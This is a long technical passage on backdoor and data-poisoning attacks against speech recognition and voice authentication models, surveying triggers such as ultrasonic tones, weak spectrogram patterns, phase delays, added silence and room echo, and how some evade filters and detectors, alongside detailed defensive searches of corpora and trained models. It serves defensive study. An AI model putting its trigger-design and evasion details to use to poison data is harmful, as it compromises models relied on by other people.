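Because filtering comes too late, the published countermeasures check recordings for traces of the conversion. *DolphinAttack* reported that a support vector machine, a standard classifier, could separate converted commands from normal recordings.

LipRead, a later detector, measures the power below 50 Hz, a correlation coefficient, and the asymmetry of the waveform. The first and last detect effects of the m² term, which adds low-frequency energy and pushes the waveform more to one side than the other. But LipRead was designed for ultrasonic speech, and Tuner's signal got past it in 87.9% of cases. Li and colleagues explain that a combination of steady sine waves is nearly symmetrical and, unlike a voice, doesn't concentrate energy below 50 Hz.

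Li and colleagues had far better results with NormDetect, which learns what normal recordings look like and needs no examples of attacks. It reconstructs a recording's spectrum and treats a large error as a sign of an attack. They fitted it to 30,042 normal recordings and extended it to compare the two channels of a stereo recording, since ultrasound reaches two microphones differently from a voice. They report 97.82% for detecting Tuner. They don't give a separate false-alarm rate, which operators of a busy system would need because nearly all the recordings it receives are harmless.

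Other proposals change the hardware. EarArray uses several microphones and relies on the fact that ultrasound is more directional than audible sound and fades faster with distance. It may require a different arrangement of microphones. GuardSignal transmits its own ultrasound to cancel the attacker's, which requires extra equipment and power.

Only some of this helps with a corpus. Most speech corpora are mono, which rules out comparing two channels. A maintainer can measure low-frequency energy and asymmetry in any file, but many recording chains suppress rumble by removing everything below 50 or 80 Hz, which erases the clearest trace. This is another reason to run such checks on the original uploads. An attacker who computes the poisoned clips can also leave the traces out, although the clips would then match a real microphone less well.

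An attacker can't simply raise the power to reach a distant microphone. Very strong ultrasound becomes audible, because the air and the ultrasonic loudspeaker also distort it.

### Weak patterns spread across the spectrogram

An attacker can also avoid ultrasound and hide a trigger under background noise. Zhang and colleagues (not the group that wrote *DolphinAttack*) did this in their 2024 paper, partly because ordinary loudspeakers can play sounds from 0 to 8 kHz and low-pass filters don't remove them.

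The paper describes its trigger as a pattern in the "frequency domain of the audio spectrogram", which is easy to misread as a statement about pitch. A spectrogram already has a frequency axis. The researchers treat the finished spectrogram as a picture and apply a second Fourier transform to it, along its rows and its columns. In their example, the spectrogram has 129 frequency rows, each 62.5 Hz apart, and 124 frames, each 8 milliseconds apart. If S(k, n) is the value in row k and frame n, the second transform is

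F(u, v) = Σₖ Σₙ S(k, n) e^(−2πi(uk/129 + vn/124)).

Each pair (u, v) stands for a pattern of stripes across the whole picture. With u = 0 and v = 10, all audio frequencies grow stronger and weaker together, ten times during the clip. With u = 10 and v = 0, the stripes are horizontal and about 800 Hz apart. When neither number is zero, the stripes run diagonally. "High frequency" here refers to fine stripes, which describe sharp edges in the picture, and not to the pitch of the sound.

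A stripe pattern spreads its energy over almost 16,000 cells, so it can be very weak in each one. Zhang and colleagues first checked that networks use such patterns. They trained a network on ten words and gave it spectrograms containing only the finest 0.5% of the stripe patterns. It still recognised 46.1% of the words, compared with 88.9% with the full spectrogram and 10% for guessing, even though the peak volume had fallen by more than 90%.

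To build a trigger, the attacker adds one stripe pattern at a time to clean recordings, measures how much a network's output changes, and combines the most influential patterns at low volume. The victim's network can have a different design from the one used to build the trigger. In tests, triggers built on one word recogniser still succeeded at least 93.09% of the time against another.

The paper states that poisoning about 2% of the training data is enough. However, the success rates it tabulates come from a poisoning rate of 5%, which is more than twenty times the 0.21% in the 80-clip example with the 21 kHz tone. The results for poisoned training data were:

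| Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Audio files, word recognition | 99.19–99.93% |
| Audio files, speaker recognition | 98.22–99.91% |
| Loudspeaker plays speech and trigger together | 41.0–49.5%; with simulated rooms in training, 80.5–90.5% |
| Loudspeaker plays the trigger while a person speaks | 35.0–41.0%; with simulated rooms in training, 65.5–72.0% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.48 percentage points. The "simulated rooms", artificial echoes that the attacker adds to the trigger in the poisoned clips so that the network learns how it sounds after travelling through a room, roughly doubled the success rate. The tests with live speakers involved three people in one office and a word recogniser that got only about 73% of clean clips right, so the exact figures may not carry over to a better model.

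### Is a sound below the noise floor inaudible?

Zhang and colleagues call the trigger completely inaudible, based on the ratio of its power to that of the background noise, averaged over a short stretch such as the first 0.2 seconds. In the main tests with poisoned data, the trigger was 10.6 to 30.1 decibels below the noise. In a later comparison with other attacks, it was only 3.54 decibels below, with about 44% of the noise's power.

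They report no listening test, and a ratio below zero decibels doesn't show that the trigger is inaudible. The ear separates sounds by frequency, so people can often hear a steady tone whose power is well below the total power of a noise that covers the whole spectrum. A pattern spread over many frequencies is harder to hear, which favours the attacker here. But a studio recording has almost no noise to hide a trigger that the noise in a quiet office would mask, so a reviewer who turns up the volume in the pauses might hear it.

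### What signal processing did to the weak pattern

In the paper's two signal-processing tests, reducing the audio from 16 to 8 bits lowered the attack success rate from 98.94% to 98.07%, and a median filter left it between 96.75% and 98.94%, depending on the filter's size. The attack also got past three defences that examine trained models or their inputs (Neural Cleanse, STRIP and fine-pruning).

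These two tests provide limited evidence about a poisoned corpus, because the researchers ran them on the training-service version of their attack, which optimises the trigger together with the model. They used spoken digits sampled at 48 kHz. If they kept that rate, the largest median filter, with nine samples, covered less than 0.2 milliseconds, which smooths speech only slightly.

The result for 8-bit audio is also hard to explain. The paper reports that the trigger was 58.7 decibels below the background noise. The rounding noise of 8-bit audio is only about 50 decibels below the loudest possible tone, so it should have been stronger than the trigger. The network may have detected the trigger anyway, since a network can detect a known pattern under noise if the pattern is long enough. Or the trigger may have been stronger later in the clip, outside the stretch used for the measurement.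 The paper doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

The experiments include no low-pass filter and no resampling, but the word recordings were 16 kHz Speech Commands clips, which were already limited to frequencies below 8 kHz, and the attack still succeeded in more than 99% of cases. A lower cutoff would remove the upper rows of the spectrogram and leave the stripes in the lower ones. A 4 kHz cutoff would leave half of every stripe pattern, and it is not known whether a network would still respond to that half.

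Zhang and colleagues suggest two defences for a model's owner but test neither. One is to train several models on different datasets and take a majority vote, since an attacker is unlikely to have poisoned them all. The other is to group the training recordings by acoustic features and look for clips far from others with the same label. The second method suits checking a corpus because it relies on the false labels, not the trigger. It works only if the poisoned clip still resembles the word actually spoken, which is likely with a trigger this weak.

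### Pitch, with a second sound hidden underneath

The remaining attacks alter the speech itself. Bartolini and colleagues summarise an attack by Cai and colleagues that raises the pitch of a recording and then hides a high-frequency sound in its loudest part. A loud sound makes a weaker one near it hard to hear, an effect called masking. A listener may therefore miss the added sound and notice only that the voice is slightly high, which is unremarkable in a corpus with many speakers. The tests used Speech Commands, whose clips are sampled at 16 kHz. Unless someone first converted the clips to a higher rate, the added sound lies below 8 kHz, and an 8 kHz filter would leave both changes in place.

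### Phase and group delay

The Fourier transform of a recording gives each frequency component a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position within its cycle. People are much less sensitive to changes in phase than in magnitude, and several attacks exploit this. PhaseBack writes fixed phase values into selected parts of the spectrogram, and StealthPhase inserts phase patterns from another recording. Such changes may still be audible. Li and colleagues noticed a slight electrical noise in recordings altered by PhaseBack.

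Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, use a gentler method. They pass each poisoned recording through an all-pass filter, which changes the phase of every frequency but leaves its strength as it was. Their basic filter has the form

A(z) = (r² − bz⁻¹ + z⁻²) / (1 − bz⁻¹ + r²z⁻²),

where r and b set the shape of the phase change. The numerator has the same coefficients as the denominator, in reverse order. At every audio frequency the two therefore have the same size, and their ratio has a magnitude of exactly 1.

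The filter delays some frequencies more than others. The delay at frequency ω, called the group delay, is τ(ω) = −dφ/dω, where φ(ω) is the phase change at ω. Every poisoned recording gets the same pattern of delays, and the network learns to associate this pattern with the target speaker.

This works even on networks that receive only the strength of each frequency. An all-pass filter preserves these strengths over the whole recording but shifts some of the energy slightly in time. A spectrogram measures strength in short frames, so a delay that moves energy across the edge of a frame changes the values in both frames.

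Xiong and colleagues tested the trigger with 251 speakers from each of two public collections and three types of network, one of which works on raw samples. The attack success rate exceeded 94% in all six combinations and averaged 97%, while accuracy on normal recordings stayed close to that of clean models. Objective measures suggest that the trigger largely preserves the sound and words of the speech. The trigger's success varied with the network and with changes to the audio, including playback through a real loudspeaker.

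All the recordings had a sampling rate of 16 kHz, so the trigger works without frequencies above 8 kHz. A filter with a lower cutoff would remove the delays at frequencies above the cutoff and keep those below it. If the filter adds its own delays, it adds the same ones to every recording, so the poisoned recordings still differ from the clean ones.

### Modulation and added silence

Modulation can serve as a trigger without any ultrasound. Xiong and colleagues mention two such attacks, ASMA and FSMA, which apply the same modulation to different recordings. In the simplest form, the attacker varies the loudness of a voice at a fixed rate. Each component of the speech at frequency f then gains two weaker components, at f plus and f minus that rate. If the rate is 10 Hz, the new components lie only 10 Hz from the original, so an 8 kHz filter removes practically none of the change. A listener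 could easily mistake a slight variation in loudness for an unsteady voice or a poor connection.

Silence is an even less noticeable trigger. Bartolini and colleagues describe an attack that adds short stretches of zeros to a recording. Because these stretches contain no sound, nobody can hear them and no filter can remove them by frequency. The attack's designers tried to cut them out with two voice activity detectors, programs that separate speech from everything else. Neither disabled the trigger, but Bartolini and colleagues point out that the detectors may have run with their default settings, and that the settings strongly affect the result.

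A maintainer can search the samples directly for long runs of exact zeros, which a microphone almost never produces. Many harmless clips will also contain them, because software often pads short recordings to a standard length. An unusual amount of padding is suspicious when it occurs mainly with one label.

### Room echo

A microphone in a room receives the direct sound first, then weaker, delayed copies from the walls, floor and ceiling. The room's impulse response h lists the delays and strengths of these copies. If x is the dry speech, the recording is x ∗ h, where ∗ (convolution) means adding up all the delayed copies. One known kind of attack, according to Xiong and colleagues, uses a room's impulse response as the trigger. An attacker can apply the response to poisoned clips by computer, and speech later recorded in that room will carry the trigger.

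Listeners are used to room echo. A public corpus contains recordings from kitchens, offices and cars, so a reviewer has no reason to suspect an echo added to a few hundred clips.

A low-pass filter doesn't help much against a reverberation trigger because filtering and reverberation are both convolutions, which can be applied in either order. If x is the speech, h the room's impulse response and g the filter, then g ∗ (x ∗ h) = (g ∗ x) ∗ h. Filtering the recording therefore gives the same result as playing filtered speech in the room, and the echoes remain. Proper resampling to 16 kHz also keeps the echo in the remaining band. Removing it would take dereverberation software, which also alters genuine recordings.

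### Which triggers an 8 kHz limit removes

The table lists the frequencies in the room and in the file separately where they differ. "Tested" means an attack worked on audio with nothing above 8 kHz. "Calculated" means the answer follows from how the trigger works. The watermark from the earlier filter experiment belongs here too.

| Trigger | Frequencies used | Does an 8 kHz limit remove it? |
|---|---|---|
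| Plain 21 kHz tone | 21 kHz | yes, except perhaps a trace of its onset |
| Training clips that imitate converted ultrasound | above 20 kHz in the room, speech band in the file | no (calculated) |
| Tuner, at enrolment | above 20 kHz in the room, mainly 0–4 kHz in the recording | no (tested) |
| Weak stripe patterns in the spectrogram | 0–8 kHz | no (tested) |
| Audio watermark | at least partly below 3.8 kHz | no (tested with a 3.8 kHz filter) |
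| Raised pitch with a masked sound | speech band, in 16 kHz clips | no (calculated) |
| Group delay | speech band | no (tested) |
| Modulated loudness | wherever the speech has energy | no (calculated) |
| Added silence | none | no (calculated) |
| Room echo | wherever the speech has energy | no (calculated) |

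## Searching the recordings for a planted ultrasonic signal

A low-pass filter removes a planted tone, but the maintainer still doesn't know who planted it. The contributor of 80 poisoned clips may have uploaded hundreds more, some with triggers in the speech band. Other teams may also have copies of the recordings at the full sampling rate, and they can protect themselves only if someone warns them. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to several model developers. Such a company can protect every buyer by searching the recordings once before the sale.

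The search has to come before any resampling, which would erase the tone or fold it into the speech band. The maintainer should also store each upload unchanged, because a trimmed or re-encoded copy is poor evidence against anyone. Each stored file should have a record of its account name, upload time and checksum (a number computed from the file and used to detect later changes).

### The search, step by step

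1. Decode each original file at its own sampling rate, with the loader's automatic resampling switched off.
2. Cut the audio into frames of about 25 milliseconds, starting every 5 milliseconds, and compute the spectrum of each frame.
3. Measure the energy in narrow bands, about 40 Hz wide, from 16 kHz up to the Nyquist limit. For each band, keep the highest value in any frame and the median over all frames.
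4. Compare these values with other recordings by the same contributor, and with recordings other people made on the same type of device.
5. Flag files with a narrow peak that rises well above the neighbouring bands, and count how many files share each peak frequency.
6. Test whether the flagged files have one label more often than chance would explain.

The highest value reveals a short tone, while the median reveals one that lasts the whole clip. The comparison in step 4 needs other people's recordings because an attacker may add the tone to every file they upload, which makes it look like a fault in their microphone. The search starts at 16 kHz to include near-ultrasonic tones.

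Speech has little energy at high frequencies, so added sounds stand out there. *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022) makes this point about adversarial examples. In its spectra of one sentence before and after an attack, the perturbation is most prominent, relative to the speech, at high frequencies.

### Frames short enough for a 20-millisecond tone

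The shortest tone that Koffas and colleagues used lasted 20 milliseconds. In a much longer frame, most of the measurement is background noise. For a tone of amplitude A that lasts d seconds, in a frame of T seconds with s samples per second and noise of variance σ², the ratio of the tone's peak to the noise in its band is

R = A²sd²/(4σ²T) if the frame is longer than the tone, and
R = A²sT/(4σ²) if it is shorter.

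The ratio is highest when the frame and the tone have the same length. The table shows how much the ratio falls with other frame lengths, for a 20-millisecond tone and for one piece of the version that Koffas and colleagues cut into five.

| Frame length | Loss for a 20 ms tone | Loss for one 4 ms piece |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 6 dB | 1 dB |
| 25 ms | 1 dB | 8 dB |
| 171 ms (8,192 samples at 48 kHz) | 9 dB | 16 dB |
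| 1 second | 17 dB | 24 dB |

A frame of 25 milliseconds is a good compromise. Starting one every 5 milliseconds guarantees that at least one frame contains the whole 20-millisecond tone. A second pass with 5-millisecond frames covers the split tone.

The threshold for a peak depends on the number of values measured. A one-second clip at 44.1 kHz has 196 frames and about 152 bands above 16 kHz, or nearly 30,000 values. In steady noise, a value exceeds x times its average with probability e^(−x). To limit such values to 1% of clean clips, we set 30,000 × e^(−x) = 0.01, so x is about 15, or 12 dB above the average noise.

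A tone that just reaches this threshold would raise the energy in the top mel band of the earlier example by only about 20%, because that band is 3.5 kHz wide and contains far more noise. A pure tone strong enough for the model to learn easily should therefore be easy to find. Real noise is less steady than this calculation assumes, so the maintainer should set the final threshold using recordings they trust. The software also needs a small fixed noise floor to avoid dividing by zero on digital silence.

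The maintainer can measure how many tones the search misses by adding tones of various strengths and lengths to copies of trusted clips and then searching those copies. The copies must stay out of the corpus.

### Harmless sounds above 16 kHz

| Source | What it looks like | How it differs from a planted tone |
|---|---|---|
| Consonants such as "s" | broad noise during speech | no narrow peak |
| Keys, clicks and overloaded microphones | short bursts across the whole band | no single frequency |
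| Power supplies and dimmed lights | steady narrow lines, sometimes drifting | present in everything recorded at that place |
| Animal repellers, and shop or phone signals near 19 kHz | narrow tones, often pulsed | depends on place and time |
| Stereo FM radio | a faint line at exactly 19 kHz | only in broadcast material |
| Lossy codecs and poor upsampling | isolated patches, or a mirror image of the lower band | the same pattern in files with the same processing |

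None of these sources depends on the label, except that some words contain an "s" and others don't. A search that measured only total energy would therefore flag "six" and "yes" more often than "on". Searching for narrow peaks largely avoids this problem.

### Most flagged clips may be clean

The thirty-word training set used by Koffas and colleagues has 37,281 clips. Suppose 80 are poisoned, and a search flags all of them along with 1% of the 37,201 clean clips, or about 372. Only 80 of the 452 flagged clips (18%) would be poisoned, so a maintainer who banned everyone who contributed a flagged clip would mostly punish innocent people.

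Sorting the flagged clips by label reveals the attack. If the thirty words are equally common, each label has about 12 false flags. The target label, "on", also has the 80 poisoned clips, for a total of about 92. Counts that average 12 typically vary by 3 or 4, so 92 can't be a coincidence.

With 20 poisoned clips, the target label "on" would have about 32 flags. At least one of the thirty labels would reach that number by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 clean corpora. With 10 poisoned clips, "on" would have about 22 flags, which at least one label would reach by chance in almost a quarter of clean corpora.

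Counting flagged clips by label and frequency together is far more sensitive. The 30 labels and 152 frequency bands give 4,560 combinations, so 372 false flags average 0.08 per combination. Five flagged clips with the same label and the same peak frequency would occur by chance in about one clean corpus in 8,000. An attacker might vary the frequency slightly from clip to clip, so it's worth repeating the count with wider bands.

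All these probabilities assume that false flags are spread evenly across labels. But a volunteer with a humming laptop may have recorded only one of the words, which would link the hum to that label without any attack. The maintainer can check whether the same person's recordings under other labels also contain the peak. When labels have different numbers of clips, the share of flagged clips is a better measure than the count.

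Listening to the flagged clips is far more productive than checking random ones. If the attacker chose clips at random, a reviewer who plays the 92 flagged "on" clips will hear a word other than "on" in about 77 of them.

A search that finds most of the poisoned clips may still leave enough for an attack. If it finds 60 of the 80, 20 remain, which is as many as Koffas and colleagues needed with long tones. Once the maintainer knows the frequency, they should search the whole corpus again at that frequency alone. This second search checks far fewer values per clip, so the maintainer can lower the threshold without raising the rate of false alarms.

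The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on the corpus being searched. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) trained a detector to recognise poisoned images by their high-frequency content (fine detail). It found 98.5% of them on average. Half the images in each test were clean, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the published accuracies. The detector wrongly flagged about 2% of clean images from the collection of everyday objects it was trained on, but about 63% of clean images of German traffic signs. After further training based on 100 clean traffic signs, the rate was still about 17% in most tests. A speech detector's false-alarm rate could rise similarly when it is moved from studio recordings to phone recordings.

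### When labels are transcripts

A transcript has no single label to count, so the maintainer has to test individual words and short phrases. A word that occurs in one transcript in a thousand should appear, on average, in fewer than one of 452 flagged recordings, so a word that appears in ten of them is worth investigating.

The position of a word in the recording can also matter. *GhostWord* (2026) describes an attack on speech recognition that pairs each of several sounds, about 400 milliseconds long, with a target word. For every poisoned recording, the attacker picks a random word from the transcript, uses a forced-alignment model to find when that word is spoken, and places one of the sounds over it.

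A maintainer can use the same kind of software in reverse, to find the transcript word spoken at each flagged peak. If peaks at one frequency repeatedly coincide with the same word, they are the transcript equivalent of 92 flags on "on". One recording can contain several of these triggers, so the search should record every peak, not just the strongest.

A second check is to transcribe a band-limited copy with an independent recogniser and compare the two transcripts. An inserted phrase like the one in the Whisper experiment by Bartolini and colleagues would show up as words in the supplied transcript that nobody spoke. Ordinary transcription mistakes will also cause many differences, but they shouldn't add the same phrase mainly to recordings with a high-frequency peak.

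### When labels are correct or the trigger is everywhere

In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to recordings that already have the target label and changes no labels. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.8% attack success rate against speech models that interpret spoken requests, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The paper notes that people can hardly detect such recordings by inspection, because the speech and the label agree.

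Listening to flagged clips then reveals no false labels, but counting the flags by label still works. If 80 genuine "on" clips contain the tone, "on" still has far more flags than any other label. The maintainer then has to judge whether the contributor's device or room could have produced the peak.

Some attackers deliberately add the trigger to examples with other labels too. Gao and colleagues describe partial backdoors, which respond to the trigger only in inputs from one chosen class. They trained one on images by poisoning 1% of the data and adding the trigger to another 2% without changing the labels, so that the model would learn to ignore it in other classes. In the speech example, this would mean 80 poisoned clips and 160 correctly labeled clips with a tone. If those 160 were spread over all the labels, each label would gain about five flagged clips, and "on" would still stand out.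 The shared frequency would be even more obvious, because it would appear in 240 clips instead of 80.

None of these counts help against an attack that adds no signal. Krčo and colleagues mention one that converts some training recordings into another speaker's voice and uses that voice as the trigger.

### A detector for voice authentication

Koffas and colleagues expect detectors to have difficulty with so few poisoned clips. Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues state in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems* (2025) that spectral analysis easily reveals ultrasonic triggers. Neither paper tests its claim. Both could be right, because Koffas and colleagues were referring to methods that examine a trained model or its responses. The detectors described below have all been tried on speech data, but none on an ultrasonic trigger.

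The detector by Mohammadi and colleagues is the closest to the search described above. It adds up the energy in a chosen frequency band for each frame and counts the frames where this exceeds a fixed multiple of the recording's average. It also gives each recording x a score:

score = w₁ × average pitch + w₂ × HF + w₃ × (pitch variance / average pitch) + w₄ × (HF variance / HF),

where HF is the energy above 4 kHz and w₁ to w₄ are adjustable weights. The system then decides about whole accounts. It marks an account as triggered if enough of its recordings contain a moderate number of bursts, and otherwise uses the recordings' scores.

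The researchers tested it on LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb, two collections with many speakers. They limited each account to ten three-second recordings and added the trigger, which combined raised pitch with a short high-pitched sound, to every recording in 5% of the accounts. They don't give the sound's frequency, but it can't have been ultrasonic in the LibriSpeech files, which are sampled at 16 kHz.

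According to the paper, the frequency analysis missed no triggered accounts. The totals in the paper's charts imply that it wrongly flagged 30 of about 2,100 accounts (1.4%) in LibriSpeech and 28 of about 940 (3.0%) in VoxCeleb. It set aside another 112 accounts in LibriSpeech and 59 in VoxCeleb for manual inspection, most of them legitimate. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that background noise, unusual vocalisation and partial silence caused the false alarms. At these false-alarm rates, the analysis would flag roughly 28 to 60 innocent people in a corpus with 2,000 contributors and one attacker.

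In the second stage, a neural network trained on the first stage's results classified the accounts again. It found 96% to 98% of the triggered accounts, and 71% to 81% of the accounts it flagged were triggered. The paper reports that attack success fell from 95–100% to between 4% and 15%. The 95–100% range comes from the paper that introduced the attack, whose experiments used one-second commands, so the two ranges were not measured on the same system.

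The burst count would miss an ultrasonic tone that runs through the whole recording at constant strength, because the tone raises the average along with every frame, so no frame exceeds a multiple of that average. This is the tone that worked best for Koffas and colleagues. Comparing each band with its neighbours avoids the problem.

The published rule for accounts also seems to contain an error. The rule calculates a confidence value that rises with the share of suspicious recordings, but then classifies the account as legitimate if that value is high. The paper's example results don't follow this rule, so anyone who reimplements the method should check the direction of the comparison.

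The analysis took about four to five seconds per account on one computer. At that speed, analyzing the 3,766 hours of English in Common Voice would take three to four weeks. Searching only for narrow peaks should be faster because it doesn't require estimating pitch, and maintainers can split the files among many machines.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) explains two older methods of searching for poisoned recordings. Both start by training a network on the suspect data and recording its internal response to every training example, one label at a time.

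Activation clustering groups the network's responses to examples with the same label and tries to identify any poisoned group. It assumes that clean and poisoned examples form separate groups because the network recognises them by different features. One way to check a group is to train a new model without it.

Spectral signatures uses an outlier score instead. If rᵢ is the response to example i, r̄ the average response for the label and v the direction in which the responses vary most, the score is

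((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².

The maintainer removes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the average responses to clean and poisoned examples are far enough apart. "Spectral" refers to the mathematics of the covariance matrix, not to sound frequencies.

The network used for these checks must receive the wideband audio, or its responses will show no sign of an ultrasonic trigger.

### Clustering without labels

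Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues compared both methods with one of their own in *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2023). The paper first appeared at a speech recognition workshop in Taipei in December 2023, and a version went online in June 2026.

Their method trains a network called DINO on the suspect recordings without using the labels. DINO's teacher and student receive differently altered versions of the same clip, and the student is trained to match the teacher's output. The researchers sorted the resulting representations into 1,000 clusters, kept the clips that had the most common label in their cluster and discarded the rest. They then applied linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which used the remaining labels to separate the classes more clearly, and clustered again.

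In the main test, they added a quiet clap to 10% of the clips labelled as unknown words and relabelled them "left". The first three columns below refer to the finished model and the poisoned clips, and the last refers to the clean clips.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Poisoned clips removed | Clean clips removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.75% | 86.91% | 0% | 0% |
| Random removal | 99.51% | 86.03% | 29.78% | 30.04% |
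| Activation clustering | 99.26% | 85.28% | 4.23% | 24.39% |
| Spectral signatures | 99.51% | 70.84% | 70.27% | 43.29% |
| DINO clustering | 1.72% | 93.64% | 99.57% | 7.42% |
| DINO clustering with LDA | 0.25% | 91.37% | 99.72% | 5.50% |

The accuracy figures include the poisoned test clips, so they rise when the attack fails.

This was a hard test for the older methods. The attack added 5,407 poisoned clips to a label with only 3,577 genuine ones, so about 60% of the "left" clips were poisoned, and methods that look for outliers work poorly when most examples are poisoned. Thebaud and colleagues note that both older methods had worked when a lower proportion of clips was poisoned. The comparison doesn't show which method would do best with 80 poisoned clips, which would make up only about 6% of the "on" clips.

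DINO clustering failed when the clap was at 50% volume instead of 10%. It removed only 0.02% of the poisoned clips, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. This is probably because the clap dominated the representations, so the poisoned clips formed their own clusters, in which "left" was the most common label. A tone in an otherwise empty band could have the same effect. The maintainer might avoid this by computing the representations from 16 kHz copies, though nobody has tested this combination. A poisoned clip of "seven" should then fall among other clips of "seven", where its label should stand out.

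The method also flags clean clips by mistake. It removed 5.45% of the clips in an unpoisoned dataset. At that rate, it would flag about 2,000 clean clips in the thirty-word example, so the 80 poisoned clips would make up about 4% of all flagged clips.

Thebaud and colleagues reduced this loss by removing clips from only the most suspicious class. But in one test with about 300 poisoned clips, this version flagged the wrong class and left every poisoned clip in place. The same could happen in an attack with 80 clips.

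*Detecting Poisoning Attacks against Speech Datasets using Variational Autoencoders* (2023) also starts without labels. It trains a network to compress the recordings, then clusters the compressed versions within each class. It reports better results than two popular defences on an audio dataset.

### Unknown poisoning rates and missing clean data

A maintainer usually doesn't know what share of a corpus is poisoned, if any. Gao and colleagues point out that the spectral signatures method needs this number to decide how many examples to remove. Of the seven earlier detectors they compare, only ASSET doesn't depend on the poisoning rate. But ASSET and four of the others require a set of recordings already known to be clean.

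Gao and colleagues then ran two of these detectors on an unpoisoned image collection. ASSET flagged 37% of it, and a method called CT flagged 6.59%. Their own method, Telltale, which requires neither a known poisoning rate nor clean data, flagged 1.24%.

Telltale records the training loss for each example after every pass through the data. It keeps only the later passes, when training has settled, and compresses this history. A Fourier transform then shows how the loss fluctuates, and a clustering program flags the outliers. These frequencies describe changes in the loss during training, so Telltale doesn't directly analyse the pitch of a recording.

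In two audio tests, it did well:

| Data | Trigger | Share poisoned | Poisoned clips found | Clean clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small version of Speech Commands, 6,400 clips | cough | 3% | 97.32% | 0.13% |
| Spoken digits, 25,000 clips | random noise | 1% | 94.65% | 0.27% |

If these rates held for the thirty-word example, Telltale would find about 76 to 78 of the 80 poisoned clips and flag between 48 and 100 clean ones, far fewer than at the 1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier. But only 0.21% of the clips in that example are poisoned, about a fifth of the lower poisoning rate in the audio tests. The only evidence for poisoning rates that low comes from images, where Telltale found 96% of the poisoned examples in an attack that poisoned 0.05% of the data.

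Telltale uses the loss rather than the label, so it could also work on data labelled with transcripts. Gao and colleagues tested it on a model without classes, which estimates ages from photographs, but not on speech transcription. Telltale still requires a full training run on wideband audio, so a maintainer would sensibly start with the search for narrow peaks, which takes much less computation.

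## Searching a trained model for frequencies that force its output

A company that downloads a finished speech model, or gets one back from an outside training service, often has no training recordings to search. Even when it has them, the search can be inconclusive. Ten clips labelled "on" may share a peak at 19.3 kHz because an attacker planted it, or because a volunteer recorded them beside a humming laptop. In either case, a tester can search the model itself for frequencies that push its output towards one label, whatever the speaker says.

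"Frequency-space trigger mining" is a fair description of such a search, but no published method appears to have that name. Researchers first developed most of the procedures it covers for images, and little of this work concerns speech. In the paper on their detector STEP, Wang and colleagues describe backdoor defences for audio as still in their infancy.

### A sweep of single tones

The simplest procedure requires no access to the model's internals, only a way to submit audio and read the answer:

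1. Run 100 clean clips, spread over all the labels, through the model and note each answer.
2. Add a steady 0.5 kHz tone to every clip and run them again.
3. Repeat in steps of 0.5 kHz up to 22 kHz. This makes 44 tones and 4,400 queries.
4. For each tone and each label, count the clips of other words whose answer changes to that label.

A tone's collapse rate is its highest count divided by the number of clips of other words. If 97 clips contain a word other than "on" and adding a tone makes the model label 95 of them "on", the collapse rate is 98%.

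The tone should last for the whole clip, because networks learned long tones most easily from a few examples. Fading it in and out over a few milliseconds prevents clicks, which would add other frequencies to the test. The right strength is less clear because Koffas and colleagues don't state how strong their tone was. Testing three levels, such as 20, 40 and 60 decibels below full scale, brings the total to 13,200 queries, which a small word classifier can process within minutes.

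The sweep doesn't have to match an ultrasonic trigger's exact frequency if the model uses mel bands. In the earlier example with 40 bands up to 22.05 kHz, tones at 20.5, 21 and 21.5 kHz all fall only in the top band, so they change the features in nearly the same way. Below about 2.2 kHz, however, some bands are less than 500 Hz wide and may receive no test tone. Placing one tone at the centre of each band tests every band and takes 400 fewer queries.

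### What a backdoor would look like

The figures below are invented to illustrate possible results for three thirty-word models. Each cell gives the collapse rate and the label that the clips changed to.

| Tone added | Model with a 21 kHz backdoor | Clean model, barely affected | Clean model, easily confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kHz | 14%, "no" | 12%, "no" | 35%, "no" |
| 12 kHz | 6%, "two" | 5%, "two" | 60%, "six" |
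| 19 kHz | 48%, "on" | 5%, "two" | 66%, "six" |
| 21 kHz | 98%, "on" | 6%, "two" | 70%, "six" |
| 22 kHz | 71%, "on" | 5%, "two" | 64%, "six" |

The case in the last column could well occur. A network trained on speech with nothing above 8 kHz, as in the original experiment, has never received energy in its upper mel bands. A tone there produces feature values unlike any in its training data, and training did not determine how the network should respond to them. With the tone added, the network may well give the same word for most clips even if no one has attacked it.

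A backdoor trained on one frequency should act over a fairly narrow range, while this kind of confusion can extend over the whole empty region. That difference is only a hint, and the tester can get better evidence by training reference models on trusted recordings, using the suspect model's design, features and sampling rate. If the suspect model were no different from 19 clean references, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of having the highest collapse rate. Training 19 references is practical for networks as small as those in the 21 kHz experiment, but not for a large pretrained model, which the tester has to compare with a few published models of the same type instead.

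### Triggers that single tones don't reveal

A model trained to respond to two simultaneous tones may not respond to either one alone. The 44 tones form 946 pairs, so testing every pair on 100 clips takes 94,600 queries, and testing every group of three takes 1.3 million. If the trigger is a series of short pulses, a continuous tone may not resemble it closely enough to activate it. Adding tones doesn't test phase patterns, such as the group delays that Xiong and colleagues used.

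A trigger may also work on only one spoken word, like the partial backdoors that Gao and colleagues trained on images. With 100 clips and thirty words, the sweep includes only three or four clips of that word, so the collapse rate stays near 3% even if the trigger works on it every time. Testing thirty clips of each word and counting the results separately for each word would solve this, but would take nine times as much computation.

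If a service converts all audio to 16 kHz with a proper filter, the 28 of the 44 tones that lie above 8 kHz are removed before they reach the model. Without the filter, the tones at 5, 11 and 21 kHz all arrive as 5 kHz and give practically the same output, which shows that the filter is missing.

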